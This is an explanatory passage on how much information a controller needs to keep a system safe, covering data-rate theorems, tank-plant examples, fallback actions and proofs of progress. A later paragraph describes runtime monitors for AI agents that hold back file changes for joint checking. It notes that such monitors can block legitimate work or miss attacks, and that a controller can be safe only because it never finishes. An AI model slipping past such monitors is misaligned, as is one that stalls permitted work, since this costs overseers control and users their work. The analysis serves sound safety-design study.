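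Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) show in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* that a sufficient average data rate does not guarantee stability if the rate varies at random, as it does when messages are lost. In the example, each lost message multiplies the squared error by 16. If at least one message in 16 is lost, the average squared error grows without limit, however many bits the other messages carry.

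The theorem is about keeping errors from growing forever, and staying within fixed safety limits can take more information. Suppose w is 1 and the machine must stay in a range of width 4. Five messages keep the error within a width of 5, which is too wide, while six reduce the width to 3, so the machine can stay within the limit.

Even a stable system may need information to stay safe. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2017) gives an example in which the position x halves at each step, the controller adds a correction between −1 and 1, and a disturbance adds anything between −3 and 3. The position must stay between −4 and 4. The only safe correction is −1 at x = 4 and 1 at x = −4, so the controller needs one bit per step to learn which side x is on, although the usual theorem puts the requirement at zero.

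In all these results, the sensor sends the most useful message it can. Three bits per step about the wrong quantity would not keep the machine stable.

### What a designer can change

A controller cannot guarantee safety if the system can reach a cell where no single action is safe in every situation and the controller must act at once. A designer can split the cell with another measurement, add an action that is safe throughout it, keep the system from entering it, or let the controller wait until it can tell the situations apart.

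A light that shows whether either tank is above 110 °C is a different measurement that is enough to keep the plant with four states safe. The operator runs the plant when the light is on and shuts it down when the light is off. The operator still can't tell tanks at 70 and 70 °C from tanks at 40 and 100 °C, but shutting down is safe in both cases.

A sensor must be bought and maintained, and reading it takes time. A sensor that is sometimes wrong does not restore a strict guarantee, because both dangerous states remain possible whatever it shows. Allowing a few errors only slightly reduces the information a controller needs. Under Zhong and Zhu's bound, a controller with a 1% error rate still needs at least 1.90 bits when four equally likely states each require a different action, compared with 2 bits for no errors.

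Repeated tests can make up for noise, but slowly. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a limit on how well any series of tests can separate two states. In a standard model with random noise, this limit grows with the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests can at most double the limit.

**A new action.** The owner could install a backup pump that works while the plant is shut down. Shutting down would then be safe in all four states, and the operator would need no new information. Cruise made this kind of change when it had its taxis stay where they were after a collision. The fallback has to work in every state of the cell, including those where other equipment has failed. The controller will also use it in harmless states, which can be expensive.

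**Staying out of the cell.** The plant could heat its tanks more slowly so that they never reach 20 and 120. This needs no new sensor at the dangerous point, but the controller has to act earlier, while it still has a safe choice. The restriction also applies when nothing would have gone wrong. On the one-way track, for example, the second vehicle waits at the station every time, even if the first is moving fast enough to be out of the way soon.

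Waiting works only if it is safe in every state of the cell and a later observation is certain to split the cell. If the tank at 120 °C can go an hour without its pump, the operator can shut the plant down for ten minutes and watch the average. But if the average can either fall or stay at 70 in every state, as in the earlier example of waiting, neither reading rules out any state. In an unstable system, delay also makes the problem worse because errors grow. If they quadruple at each step, the controller needs two extra bits to make up for each step without a message.

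For AI agents, software can often delay an action's effect without stopping the agent. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's outgoing effects, such as changes to files, and checks them together before any becomes final. A monitor that must release or refuse each effect immediately has to decide on incomplete evidence, so it will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) traces the advantage of delay to earlier work showing that a monitor can enforce more rules by holding back an event and inserting it later than by stopping the program. The computer needs somewhere to store the held effects, and the monitor has to notify the agent when it refuses one, or the agent may continue as if the change had gone through.

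All four options can produce a controller that is safe because it never finishes anything. When Zhong and Zhu's software had no server information, it held its first update forever and broke no rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds a similar problem in existing systems, where blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

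A designer therefore has to prove progress separately. Zhong and Zhu do this by assigning each situation a maximum number of remaining steps and requiring every action to lower that maximum, whatever happens. With full information, a task of six updates takes at most 12 attempts, because each update needs at most two.

Without such a limit, a designer may still be able to bound the average number of attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.95 and the software can safely repeat the failures, six updates take at most 6/0.95, or about 6.3, attempts on average. But a run of failures can be any length, so no number of attempts is certain to be enough.
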